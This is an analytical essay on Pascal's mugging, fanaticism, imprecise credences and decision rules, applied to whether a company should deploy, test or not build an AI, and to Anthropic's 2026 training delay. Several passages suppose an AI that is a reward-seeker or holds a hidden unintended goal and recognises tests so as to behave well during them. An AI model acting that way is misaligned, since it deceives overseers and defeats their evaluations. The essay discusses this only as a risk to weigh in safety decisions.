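
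Most people would dismiss the mugger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a rule exactly would have no reason to do so, and that its choices would depend on tiny differences between the probabilities of bizarre possibilities. Such an agent would also be very hard to predict, because even a forecaster who knew its goal perfectly would need to know those tiny differences.

### The case for fanaticism

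Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweighs any certain modest good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of someone with $2,000 to donate. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. Another studies whether an exotic form of matter could support infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, and the donation has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing those lives about. A fanatic would choose the second charity, and would still do so if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

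Few people like this conclusion. The best argument for it is that every way of avoiding it also has unwelcome implications. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story about the devil. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that would give her ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten for a trivial extra risk, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

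If she was right to make every exchange, the last ticket must be better than the first, which is more or less fanaticism. She could deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, but then her preferences are not transitive. Otherwise, she has to refuse one of the exchanges and say that no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a tiny extra risk.

Refusing has some strange consequences. Suppose she refuses because there is a limit to how much value happy lives can add to the world. The value of ending extreme poverty today would then depend on how many happy people had lived in distant galaxies long ago. If there had been enough of them, the world would already be close to the limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people would add almost nothing. Wilkinson similarly argues that the history of ancient Egypt shouldn't affect which charity to support now.

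*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds these arguments less persuasive than they look. If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, the general principle that remote, unaffected lives never matter to a choice is inconsistent with fanaticism too. A fanatic can still use the principle if she restricts it to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

### The case against

The most common objection is that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have terrible intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but it isn't a reason to hold the opposite intuition.

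A better objection uses the St Petersburg game, in which a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the game is worth more than any prize the player can win. Whatever she wins, she would rather give it back and play again, even though the new game is no better than the one she just played. Beckstead and Thomas show that a gamble like this exists for every fanatical view that respects some very weak principles, whether or not the view uses expected utility. They also show that a fanatic who thinks infinite rewards are possible must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

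Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks and forbids only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. Both extremes have such bad consequences that a compromise of this kind seems more likely to be right than either. But this compromise doesn't provide a rule for handling Pascal's muggers, and people have proposed several.

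### Limiting how good an outcome can be

If Pascal's utility function had an upper limit of 1,000, a promise with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept could be worth no more to him than 10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000, or 10⁻¹³. He would keep his wallet while still maximising expected utility.

But the limit also affects choices without tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the limit, the extra years add almost nothing, and the right choice is the first bet, which gives them all up to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery. A lower limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because beyond a certain point it would hardly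 matter if many more people suffered.

A limit also doesn't rule out all long shots. Suppose the historians of a utopia are almost sure that its past was wonderful too. If they are right, the world's value is so close to the limit that a benefit for everyone alive adds very little. But if a conspiracy theory is true and the past was horrible, there is plenty of room for improvement. The utopians might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that helps everyone if it is false. Tarsney (2023) argues more generally in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up another very plausible principle.

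### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he argues, they will very probably end up poor and "on death's door" for nothing. Each person lives only once, so they can't make the same bet often enough to be likely to win.

Wilkinson answers that moral decisions add up across many people, so even fanatical choices bring the hoped-for benefit if enough people make them. This is true of some unlikely bets, but not of Pascal's deal. If all eight billion people on Earth accepted a deal like his every day for 50 years, they would make about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ deals, and the chance that even one succeeded would be only about 1.5%.

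It is hard to say where the threshold should be. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance of 0.9 in 100,000 is ignored, but a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain good. No threshold would exclude only the objectionable bets, because the bets just above it are about as objectionable as the ones just below.

The answer can also depend on how people group the possible results. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars. Suppose the payoffs range from −$1 to $9,999, all equally likely. On average the game pays $4,999, and almost anyone would play. But each result has a probability of one in 10,001, so a person who ignores every result less likely than one in 1,000 would ignore all of them.

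Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the most extreme results at each end. This deals with Pruss's game, but other grouping problems remain. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses the example of seatbelts. If the chance of a fatal crash is one in 10 million per journey, a driver who ignores risks below one in a million would never wear a seatbelt if she considered each journey separately. But over a lifetime of 50,000 journeys her risk is about 0.5%, well above the threshold. The threshold gives her no basis for deciding whether to consider the journeys separately or together.

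Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring some small probabilities: the evidence often can't establish what they are. This reason seems more promising. A lottery player can know that her chance of winning is one in 300 million because she can count the tickets, but nobody can tell whether a mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being an honest magician. On this view, the problem with Pascal's figure is that he made it up, and the small size of the probability only partly explains why he couldn't make a better estimate.

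But allowing for such errors doesn't by itself protect Pascal. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) supposes that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. When Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, an offer he thinks is worth 100 is really worth about 50, so he should still accept. When he guesses 10⁻²⁰, a mugger has to offer 10²² days for the deal to look worth 100, but it is really worth about 500,000. Correcting for his errors therefore makes Pascal more willing to deal with the muggers who seem least honest. Larger errors can justify larger discounts, but a large enough offer will always overcome them.

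### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

Early in the dialogue, Pascal sensibly thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. He later makes the mistake of agreeing to a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant. If the probability fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more.

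The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for this in cases that involve other people, as the encyclopaedia entry *Pascal's mugging* recounts. If one person can decide the fate of 10¹⁸ others, then almost everybody in that situation is one of the 10¹⁸ and hardly anybody is the one who decides. So a person should start out thinking that her chance of being the decider is no more than about one in 10¹⁸. The expected number of lives that depend on her is then at most about one, whatever number the mugger names. This is called a leverage penalty. (It wouldn't help Bostrom's Pascal, since the mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself.)

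Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can make a person ignore overwhelming evidence. If the odds against the mugger were 10¹⁸ to one, it would be hard but possible to bring them to even, with six independent observations that were each 1,000 times more likely if he was telling the truth. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, no evidence a human could collect in a lifetime would make a noticeable difference, even if the mugger tore open the sky and explained how he did it.

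The penalty also applies to more respectable claims. If humanity could have 10¹⁶ descendants, people alive today are in an extraordinarily influential position, and the penalty would count heavily against that claim. It might be right to start out suspicious of such claims, but an astronomer who sees a large asteroid heading for Earth should trust her observations, however many lives are at stake.

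### The optimiser's curse

Unlike the mugger in Pascal's mugging, most people who recommend speculative projects are honestly trying to estimate how much good each project would do. Their estimates can still mislead them, even if the estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low.

Suppose a foundation compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero. Its estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and it funds the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the foundation should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes this example from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With ten worthless projects the expected disappointment would be about 1.5, and with 100 about 2.5, because a larger set of estimates is more likely to include one that is far too high.

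The curse is weaker when the projects differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler found a mistake in their simulation and corrected some of their figures for this case in 2007, but the pattern held. The curse is strongest when the estimates are roughest. A foundation that compares well-studied health programmes with guesses about superintelligence will probably find one of the guesses at the top of its list, partly because guesses can be wrong by much more.

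The remedy is to adjust each estimate before ranking the options, by combining it with a prior about what such projects are usually worth.

### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this idea to charity in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), and presented it as a solution to Pascal's mugging. Suppose that projects of some kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a new one is worth 100, with a standard error of 10. If both the prior and the errors follow normal distributions, the revised mean is

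estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance) = 100 × 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.99

So an estimate of 100 becomes about 1. It looked precise, since the error was only a tenth of the estimate, but an error of 10 is huge compared with the usual differences between projects. If the error stays at a tenth of the estimate, bigger claims end up counting for less:

| Estimate | Standard error | Revised mean |
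|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The adjustment is supposed to stop the mugger. The more he promises, the less reliable his promise becomes, and its revised value falls towards zero.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails, and this one makes a project worth 100 far less likely than an error of ten standard errors. Suppose instead that 999 projects in 1,000 follow this distribution and the remaining one comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100. This prior has a heavier tail, so an estimate of 100 is much more likely to come from an exceptional project than from an enormous error, and the revised mean is about 99.

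One project in 1,000 is therefore enough to move the answer from 1 to 99. To use Karnofsky's argument against a speculative project, one has to know how often such projects turn out to be exceptional. For ordinary charities there are records. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one described in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) both use hierarchical models, which can estimate how widely the true values vary from many options together. There are no comparable records of past attempts to make superintelligence safe.

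A heavy-tailed prior doesn't by itself justify handing over a wallet to the mugger. The analyst's estimate shrinks little under such a prior because an error of ten standard errors almost never happens. That reasoning doesn't apply to the mugger's promise, since it isn't a measurement and a liar can name 10¹⁸ as easily as 10.

### Risks that are not tiny

Critics sometimes describe all concern about AI catastrophe as a Pascalian wager. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post about Pascal's mugging, complains that people use that name for any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. Whether the name fits concern about AI depends on how low the probability of catastrophe is.

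In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and more than a third gave at least 10%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Carlsmith's estimates for power-seeking AI were at least as high as the median researcher's 5%.

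These numbers are guesses, made several years ago, about something that has never happened, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. All of them could be badly wrong. But even the superforecasters' figure, about one in 260, is tens of trillions of times larger than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. A sceptic who wanted to lower an estimate of 5% to anything like Pascal's figure would need an argument with almost no chance of containing a flaw.

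None of the remedies for the mugging justifies ignoring a 5% risk. That probability is far above any cutoff that Monton's defenders would want. A limit on utility hardly weakens the case for concern, unless the limit is so low that the deaths of eight billion people barely count. The case doesn't depend on future generations either, since a 5% chance of killing everyone alive means 400 million expected deaths. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. Someone who thinks the true risk is one in a billion should argue for that figure, because calling the concern Pascalian only assumes it.

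The chance that a particular project would prevent a disaster can be much smaller than the chance of the disaster itself. Suppose a $1 billion programme would reduce the risk of disaster from 5% to 4.9%. It would have a one in 1,000 chance of saving eight billion people, which works out at $125 for each expected life saved. A donor who gives $100 pays for one ten-millionth of the programme, so the chance that her share makes the difference is about one in 10 billion. If all ten million donors decided not to give for that reason, the programme would get no money, even if they all thought it was a bargain. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such cases with voting, where one ballot almost never decides an election.

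The donor's tiny probability is harmless because it is a share of a larger probability that people can debate using evidence. Other tiny probabilities aren't like this. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that buying it has a minute chance of improving humanity's long-term future. His argument relies on fairly plausible claims about that future, not on magic. The future may well be as important as he says, but that doesn't show that buying the pint would improve it rather than make it worse.

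Arguments about AI can use the same trick. Suppose a fundraiser cites the 5% figure, then asks for $2,000 for a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe if it would otherwise happen. The combined probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 0.0004 expected lives saved among the eight billion people alive, far fewer than the same money would save through malaria charities. If he also counts 10¹⁶ future people, the expected number rises to 500. The result now depends on the number of future people and the one in a trillion figure, and the researchers who gave the 5% figure were not asked about either.

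## Choosing when no single set of probabilities is credible

Suppose a company plans to build a new AI and asks three forecasters what goals the AI will have. One thinks it will almost certainly have the goals its developers specify. Another is only fairly sure of this. The third thinks it will probably have a long-term goal that nobody intended. Each can account for everything earlier systems have done. The company could average their probabilities, but it has no good basis for weighting the forecasters.

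Some philosophers and statisticians think the company should keep all three sets of probabilities. Their approach, called imprecise credences, represents a belief by a set of probability functions when the evidence doesn't single out one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact probability for everything. If every member thinks rain is more likely than not, so does the person the committee represents. If the members disagree, she has no view about which is more likely, and she doesn't think the chances are equal either.

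### Whether a rational person needs a best guess

Suppose someone has watched one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. If she has to give each coin an exact probability of landing heads, she'll probably say 50% for both. With imprecise credences, she can say 50% for the first coin and give the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second.

Many people bet as if it matters whether the odds are known. In an example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The choices make sense for someone who likes to know the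 odds, since the chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. They also make sense for someone who suspects that the person offering the bets has rigged the urn, and that explanation doesn't need imprecise credences.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers her two bets, one after the other, on a coin she has never seen tossed. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But if her probability of heads runs from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so she might refuse both and gain nothing.

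This resembles the money pump against an agent that can't compare apples with oranges, and it has a similar answer. If she compares whole plans, she has a clear reason to take both bets, because doing so earns her $5 more than refusing both, whatever the coin's bias. The philosopher Jake Chandler and others pointed out that some rules for imprecise credences do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga later accepted this. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) goes further and argues that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both.

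One can also avoid imprecise credences by keeping a single probability and saying how easily it would change, as a reader suggests under the forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* If both coins landed heads ten times in a row, the person might raise her probability of another head from 50% to about 54% for the familiar coin and to 92% for the other. The size of each change reflects how much she knows about that coin, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer the familiar one for a single bet today.

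Imprecise credences can also be too imprecise to learn from. Suppose a forecaster's probability that an AI is a reward-seeker ranges from 10% to 90%, and she then sees a result that is nine times more likely if the AI is a reward-seeker. Her range becomes 50% to 99%. If her range had started at 0 to 100%, it would have stayed there, and no experiment could narrow it. To learn anything, she has to exclude the extremes, which takes the kind of judgement she was trying to avoid.

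### One decision under several rules

The company can deploy the AI as soon as it is ready, test it first, or not build it. The table gives invented payoffs for each choice, depending on the goal the AI turns out to have.

| | As specified | Reward-seeking | Unintended long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| Test first | 80 | 60 | −40 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each forecaster can now calculate the expected utility of each choice. The percentages are the probabilities of the three goals, in the same order.

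| Forecaster | Deploy now | Test first | Don't build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (70%, 20%, 10%) | 58 | 64 | 0 |
| Optimist (90%, 8%, 2%) | 89.2 | 76 | 0 |
| Pessimist (10%, 20%, 70%) | −122 | −8 | 0 |

The optimist would deploy the agent, the moderate would test it first and the pessimist wouldn't build it. They agree about the payoffs, so they disagree only because they make different predictions about the agent's goals.

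**Maximality** allows an act unless one rival has higher expected utility on every admissible probability function. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces the rule to the economist Amartya Sen. Here it allows all three choices, since each is some forecaster's favourite. Without the pessimist, it would rule out not building, because both remaining forecasters prefer testing.

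The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which Bradley discusses in a thesis on scientific uncertainty. The rule allows an act only if it is best on at least one admissible probability function. If the company consulted only the optimist and the pessimist, Levi's rule would forbid testing, even though both rank it second and it looks like the natural compromise. The rule would permit testing if the company also admitted weighted averages of their forecasts, as Levi thought it should.

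Under **worst-case expected utility**, a rule formalized by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the company judges each act by its lowest expected utility on any admissible probability function. Under **maximin**, the company ignores probabilities and judges each act by its lowest possible payoff.

Under **minimax regret**, the company compares each act's payoff with the best payoff it could have had if it had known the AI's goal. The difference is the act's regret. For example, if the goal is as specified, deploying has a payoff of 100 and not building has a payoff of 0, so the regret of not building is 100. The company picks the act whose largest regret across the possible goals is smallest.

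| | Lowest expected utility | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −122 | −200 | 200 |
| Test first | −8 | −40 | 40 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 100 |

So the company shouldn't build under worst-case expected utility or maximin, but should test first under minimax regret.

Each of these rules has a serious fault. Under maximin, the company would refuse to build even if it knew that the chance of an unintended goal was one in a trillion. Worst-case expected utility avoids this, but it lets the most pessimistic forecaster determine the choice, so a lot depends on who is on the committee. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* describes an earlier version of the rule, by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which each probability function has a reliability rating and only the sufficiently reliable ones count. If the pessimist's function were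 not rated reliable enough, the company would test first. But somebody has to set the ratings, and forecasts of AI goals have almost no track record to base them on.

Adding an option that nobody would take can change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the company could also build the AI purely to study dangerous goals, which would be worth 80 if the AI had an unintended goal and −50 otherwise. If the company tested instead, it could miss out on that 80, so the largest regret for testing rises from 40 to 120. The largest regret for not building is still 100, so the company should now choose not to build. It would not choose the study, which has a largest regret of 150.

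### Looking for a robust choice

In robust decision-making, people start with an act and ask how wrong their forecasts would have to be before it became a bad idea. Suppose the chance of a reward-seeker is 20%, as the moderate and the pessimist both think. Testing is then the best choice as long as the chance of an unintended goal is between about 7% and 63%. The company should deploy if the chance is below that range and shouldn't build if it is above. The forecasters may find it much easier to agree that the probability is in this range than to agree on a figure.

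A robust act should also do reasonably well when it isn't the best. The expected utility of testing is 13.2 below that of the best act by the optimist's forecast, and 8 below by the pessimist's. Deploying falls 122 below the best act by the pessimist's forecast, and not building falls 89.2 below it by the optimist's. A company that wanted to avoid a large mistake by anyone's forecast would therefore test.

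But this depends heavily on the payoffs, which are guesses too. If an AI with an unintended goal could do so much damage that testing it was worth −4,000 instead of −40, testing would beat not building only if the chance of such a goal was below about 2%. Two people with the same forecast could easily disagree by that much about the harm, and changing the decision rule wouldn't settle their disagreement.

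### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the company could study small prototypes and learn for certain what goal the full system would have. It would then deploy if the goal was as specified, test first if the AI was a reward-seeker, and not build if the goal was unintended. For the moderate, this raises the expected payoff from 64 to

0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 82

The study is therefore worth 18 to the moderate, 5.6 to the optimist and 22 to the pessimist. If it costs 5, all three should want it, even though they disagree about what to do without it.

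Real studies are less informative. If this one detected only half of all unintended goals and revealed nothing else, it would be worth 2 to the optimist, 4 to the moderate and 6 to the pessimist, so only the pessimist would run it at a cost of 5. If an AI with an unintended goal could recognise the study and behave well throughout, the study would be worth nothing to any of them.

Evidence can even seem harmful to someone with imprecise credences. Suppose someone has no idea whether a statement is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She covers the coin's original markings and tosses it, and the statement lands face up. The coin therefore landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the person's probability of heads goes from 50% to a range of 0 to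 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up.

Before looking, she would have accepted a bet that won $3 on heads and lost $1 on tails, because its expected value was $1. Afterwards, its worst-case expected value is −$1, so she refuses it under worst-case expected utility. Unless she can commit in advance to taking the bet, she would pay not to look. This is an advantage of exact probabilities, since the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who have them never expect to lose by looking at free evidence. The problem probably matters little for ordinary studies of AI, which tend to narrow the range of reasonable forecasts, but someone with imprecise credences can't assume that more research will always help her decide.

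### When waiting is costly

The company can also wait for more evidence. Waiting is attractive when the company will learn something useful and will still have the same options later. Releasing an AI may be hard to undo, especially if other people can copy it, but a company that holds it back can usually release it later.

Extra time is also more useful when there is something to study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers can learn a great deal about these dangers from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce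 the risk.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and that people are unlikely to forget how to start again. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is more worried about the conditions under which people would resume, and thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then restart from a worse position.

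They are partly talking about different downsides. Grace is right that a halt needn't last forever, but the option to resume building can lose value in the meantime. If a less careful rival takes the lead during the halt, the company can start building again but can't return to the situation it left. A halt can also delay benefits that some people won't live to receive. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a delay in medical research would mean more deaths like his. Waiting does the least harm when rivals wait too and the company has a plan for using the time.

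### Choosing the safer assumption

Sometimes people have to rely on an assumption they can't test. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) proposes choosing the assumption that limits false positives, where researchers think a method for making AI safe will work and it doesn't. Worley thinks advanced AI will probably turn out either very well or catastrophically, so a false positive could be disastrous, while a false negative, where researchers reject a method that would have worked, only delays the benefits.

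Worley's main example concerns moral facts. An AI that serves many people has to settle conflicts between what they want, and its designers could have it look for objective moral facts to guide it. Suppose there are none, but the AI decides that "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" is one. Alice wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to have any. Bob feels the same about pie. The AI could give Alice cake and Bob pie, but it might reason that each wants others to go without, and so let neither eat. Worley thinks designers should assume neither that moral facts exist nor that they don't. An AI built this way could start from values that people share, such as fairness, and adjust if it learned more.

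A company that applied this approach to AI goals might assume that good behaviour in tests doesn't show that an AI has the intended goal. It would then require other evidence before releasing the AI.

Worley admits that a strict standard means ignoring research that would have succeeded. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 proposed safety methods would work. With a lenient standard, researchers accept 16 methods that would work and 24 that wouldn't, so 60% of the methods they accept will fail. With a strict standard, they accept four that would work and one that wouldn't. Only 20% of the accepted methods will fail, but the researchers have rejected 16 of the 20 that would have worked.

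That may be a good trade if false negatives only cause delay, but it could be a bad one if a careless rival is about to build the same kind of AI, because one of the rejected methods might have prevented a catastrophe. A cautious assumption is also a poor forecast. A company may have good reason to act as if its AI could have a hidden goal, because wrongly assuming it has none would do harm, but this doesn't make a hidden goal any more likely.

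### When no act comes out ahead

Imprecise credences can leave someone with no reason to prefer any option to any other. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the traffic, and perhaps who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children could become a tyrant. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks people can set such possibilities aside, because walking past the stranger is just as likely to produce a tyrant. She finds the choice harder when people have specific reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other.

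Anti-malaria bednets save children's lives, but they may also affect population growth, natural resources, wild animals and new technology, with consequences that could last for centuries. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may have no determinate reason to fund bednets rather than a charity that grants sick children's wishes. Each charity is favoured by some reasonable probability functions, so maximality allows funding either.

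Slowing down AI raises the same problem. A slowdown could give safety researchers more time, but it could also let reckless companies catch up with careful ones. Suppose a forecaster's probability that a slowdown would reduce the overall risk ranges from 40% to 70%. If a new study shifts that range to 42% to 72%, she still can't say whether a slowdown would help. She would need much stronger evidence to decide.

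Unawareness makes the choice harder still, because even a large committee of forecasters can consider only the consequences that somebody has thought of. The most important effect of a slowdown might be one that nobody has thought of.

One reply is to reject imprecise credences. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post that shares Elga's paper of the same title, uses his argument to dismiss the challenge from unawareness. But exact probabilities wouldn't help much here. The forecaster could pick 55% and act on it, but she would have no better grounds for 55% than for 45%, which would lead her to do the opposite.

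Wide uncertainty about the future doesn't always affect a comparison. Suppose the moderate forecaster thinks that building the AI will also have a long-term effect worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and that this effect will be the same whether or not the company tests first. Deploying is then worth between −942 and 1,058, and testing between −936 and 1,064. The ranges overlap almost completely, but testing is better by 6 whatever the long-term effect is. If testing would itself change the value of the distant future by even 10 in an unknown direction, the forecaster could no longer tell which option is better.

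One could also rank acts by their worst-case expected utility, which nearly always gives an answer. But when the forecasts cover the whole future, for each act there is probably an admissible probability function under which it leads to disaster. The answer would then depend on which of these remote disasters was slightly worse.

Finally, people can accept that they don't know which act is best for the whole future and decide on other grounds. A company may have promised regulators that it would test its AI, or its staff may think it wrong to impose a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Those are good reasons to test first, but they don't support the claim that testing will make the distant future better, so a company that relies on them shouldn't make that claim. Reversible acts also offer some protection against unforeseen harm, as long as somebody notices it in time.

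### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security protecting the model's weights (its parameters). He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

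Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks while its other research continues. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

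Both figures could be right. If the purpose were to give the world more time to prepare, two or three days would be almost useless. If the purpose is to make one model safer and harder to steal, the six weeks of extra work matter more. For someone who maximises expected utility, the delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from disaster > cost of the delay

If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as losing six weeks, the work has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That seems achievable, but a forecast of when capabilities will arrive can't show whether Anthropic will achieve it.

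The delay most resembles testing first in the earlier table, which was the right choice under minimax regret. Under maximin or worst-case expected utility, the company shouldn't have built at all, because not building was always worth 0. Amodei rejects that assumption. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Suppose that if the company stopped, a rival would certainly deploy a similar AI at once. Not building would then have the same payoffs as deploying, including the −200, and the company should test first under all three rules. (Maximality would still allow any of the choices, since the optimist prefers immediate deployment.) But this result holds only if the rival doesn't deploy during the testing. The argument for a short delay instead of a halt therefore depends on rivals overtaking a company that stopped,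 but taking more than six weeks to do so. Amodei's remark that the companies are rarely more than a few months apart doesn't show that rivals would take that long, because the closest one could be only a week or two behind.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with rough numbers: things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. If nobody building it counts as going well, stopping alone is better only when the chance that someone else goes ahead is below 50%. The reader's conclusion is reasonable if rivals are almost certain to continue, but it also assumes that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, which they would presumably dispute. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining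 and would have used its computers for something else anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by pausing, and the pause is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A pause would give more time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. If others would join a halt, not building would again have a value close to 0, and a cautious rule would favour not building. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about what others would do if one company or country stopped, and better predictions of an AI's goals wouldn't resolve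 it.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

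Longer waits would help more, though perhaps less than people expect. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland's figures for other milestones are broadly similar, but both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they could share mistakes. Even 126 days is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

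The option to extend the training delay in January could be worth more than the first six weeks of delay, because Anthropic will know by then how much progress it has made. It can test its security by hiring people to try to steal the weights. It will be harder to tell whether its alignment methods have improved enough for a model it hasn't trained yet.
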